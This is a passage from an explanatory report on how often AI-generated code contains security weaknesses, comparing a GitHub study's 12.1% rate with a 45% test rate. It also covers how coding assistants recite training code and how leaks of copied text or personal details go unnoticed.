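| TypeScript | 2.5% to 7.1% |

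CodeQL checked for more types of weakness in JavaScript and TypeScript (170 each) than in Python (123), so broader coverage doesn't explain Python's higher rate. The difference may come from how the languages are used, since a script that handles files and passwords gives a model more chances to make a security mistake than one that animates a menu.

Attributing code to ChatGPT by its comments is easy to check but imperfect. The search for "use ChatGPT" could pick up a program that sends questions to ChatGPT, even if a person wrote every line of it. Schreiber and Tippe inspected samples by hand to confirm that their search terms worked, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A comment also doesn't show where the AI-generated part ends or how much the programmer changed. Programmers who credit ChatGPT may be more careful than those who don't, or they may be students trying out a new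 tool, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

The study collected only files that credited an AI tool. Without similar human-written files from the same period, the 12.1% figure can't show whether AI made the code more or less secure. A fair comparison would match files by language, purpose and project, because a professional's web server and a beginner's homework differ in many ways besides whether AI was used.

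### Why field rates for code are lower than test rates

Only 12.1% of the files in public projects had a weakness, while the models Veracode tested wrote insecure code in 45% of its tasks. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites both figures as evidence that the problem is consistent. It also gives 12.1% as the rate for Python, but that is the rate for all languages combined, and Python's was higher.

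The 12% and 45% figures can both be right. Testers choose tasks in which a particular mistake is possible, but many ordinary files don't involve a database, a password or a visitor's input. If the mistake were possible in 27% of the files on GitHub and models made it in 45% of those, the overall rate would be about 12%.

The detector could explain the whole difference. In the SecurityEval comparison, CodeQL found only about a quarter of the weaknesses that people found by hand. If it missed the same share in Schreiber and Tippe's files, the true rate would be about 48%. Nobody knows whether it did, and some of its findings may be false alarms. The rules Schreiber and Tippe used also cover maintainability, so a finding with a CWE number isn't always exploitable.

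The 12.1% is a poor estimate of the rate for AI-written code in 2026, even if it was accurate for the files in the sample, which date from February 2024 or earlier. Newer flagship models do better on attack tests than the models of that time. But a comment in a 2024 file often refers to a short piece of code copied from a chat window, whereas an agent that edits a whole project writes much more code, and its user may read less of it.

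### Working back from a published vulnerability

A static analyser reports patterns that might be dangerous. A published vulnerability is stronger evidence, because somebody has usually confirmed the flaw in real software. The standard catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers each of these flaws individually, while a CWE number refers to a type of flaw. Schreiber and Tippe used CVE records only to estimate how severe each type tends to be, so their estimates don't show how dangerous a flaw was in a particular file.

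Researchers can also use these records to find out whether an AI tool introduced a vulnerability. They find the change that fixed the flaw, search the project's history for the earlier change that introduced it, and check whether that change credits an AI tool. Some coding agents sign their work automatically, which makes this more reliable than searching for comments. But programmers can remove the signature, and code pasted from a chatbot has none, so this method is likely to undercount the vulnerabilities that AI tools introduce.

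Even an accurate count of vulnerabilities introduced by AI tools would need to be compared with how much code those tools write. If AI tools introduced 5% of newly published vulnerabilities and made 5% of all changes to the same projects, their code was about as risky as everyone else's. If they made only 2% of the changes, it was about two and a half times as risky. The count also depends on the code's age, because researchers have had years to search old human code for flaws and perhaps only weeks to search what an agent wrote last month. A rising count could reflect worse code, but also more AI-written code, more tools that sign their changes, or more people looking for flaws.

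### Copying that users rarely notice

A company that runs a coding assistant can check for memorisation by comparing everything its model produced with the training data. In 2021, GitHub did this for an early version of Copilot, using suggestions made to its own employees during an internal trial. It found that long word-for-word recitation was rare and mostly involved code that appears in many files, often when the programmer had written little for the model to build on. This agrees with the test results on repetition and context, but the model is long out of date and GitHub was assessing its own product.

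GitHub later added a setting to block suggestions that match public code. In October 2022, Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, complained publicly that Copilot still reproduced large parts of his copyrighted code with this setting on. He had asked for a very specific function, so his example shows that recitation was possible but not how often it happened to other programmers.

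Most people who receive copied text don't know the original, and a fluent paragraph gives them no reason to search for it. Aerni and colleagues found the copying in real conversations by comparing the replies with a huge archive, not through user complaints. If one reply in 10,000 contains a long copied passage, a service that writes a million replies a day will produce about 1,000 copies every ten days. If one recipient in 1,000 notices and reports the copying, the service will receive about one report in that time.

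Personal details are even harder to trace. A user who gets a stranger's phone number from a chatbot can't easily tell whether the model memorised it, made it up or found it through a web search. Many chatbots now search the web, so a word-for-word match with a website no longer shows that the model memorised anything. The provider could find out from its logs, but outsiders rarely see them except through litigation. A lack of public complaints is therefore very weak evidence that a model doesn't leak training text, and a single complaint is weak evidence that it does unless someone has ruled out the search tool.
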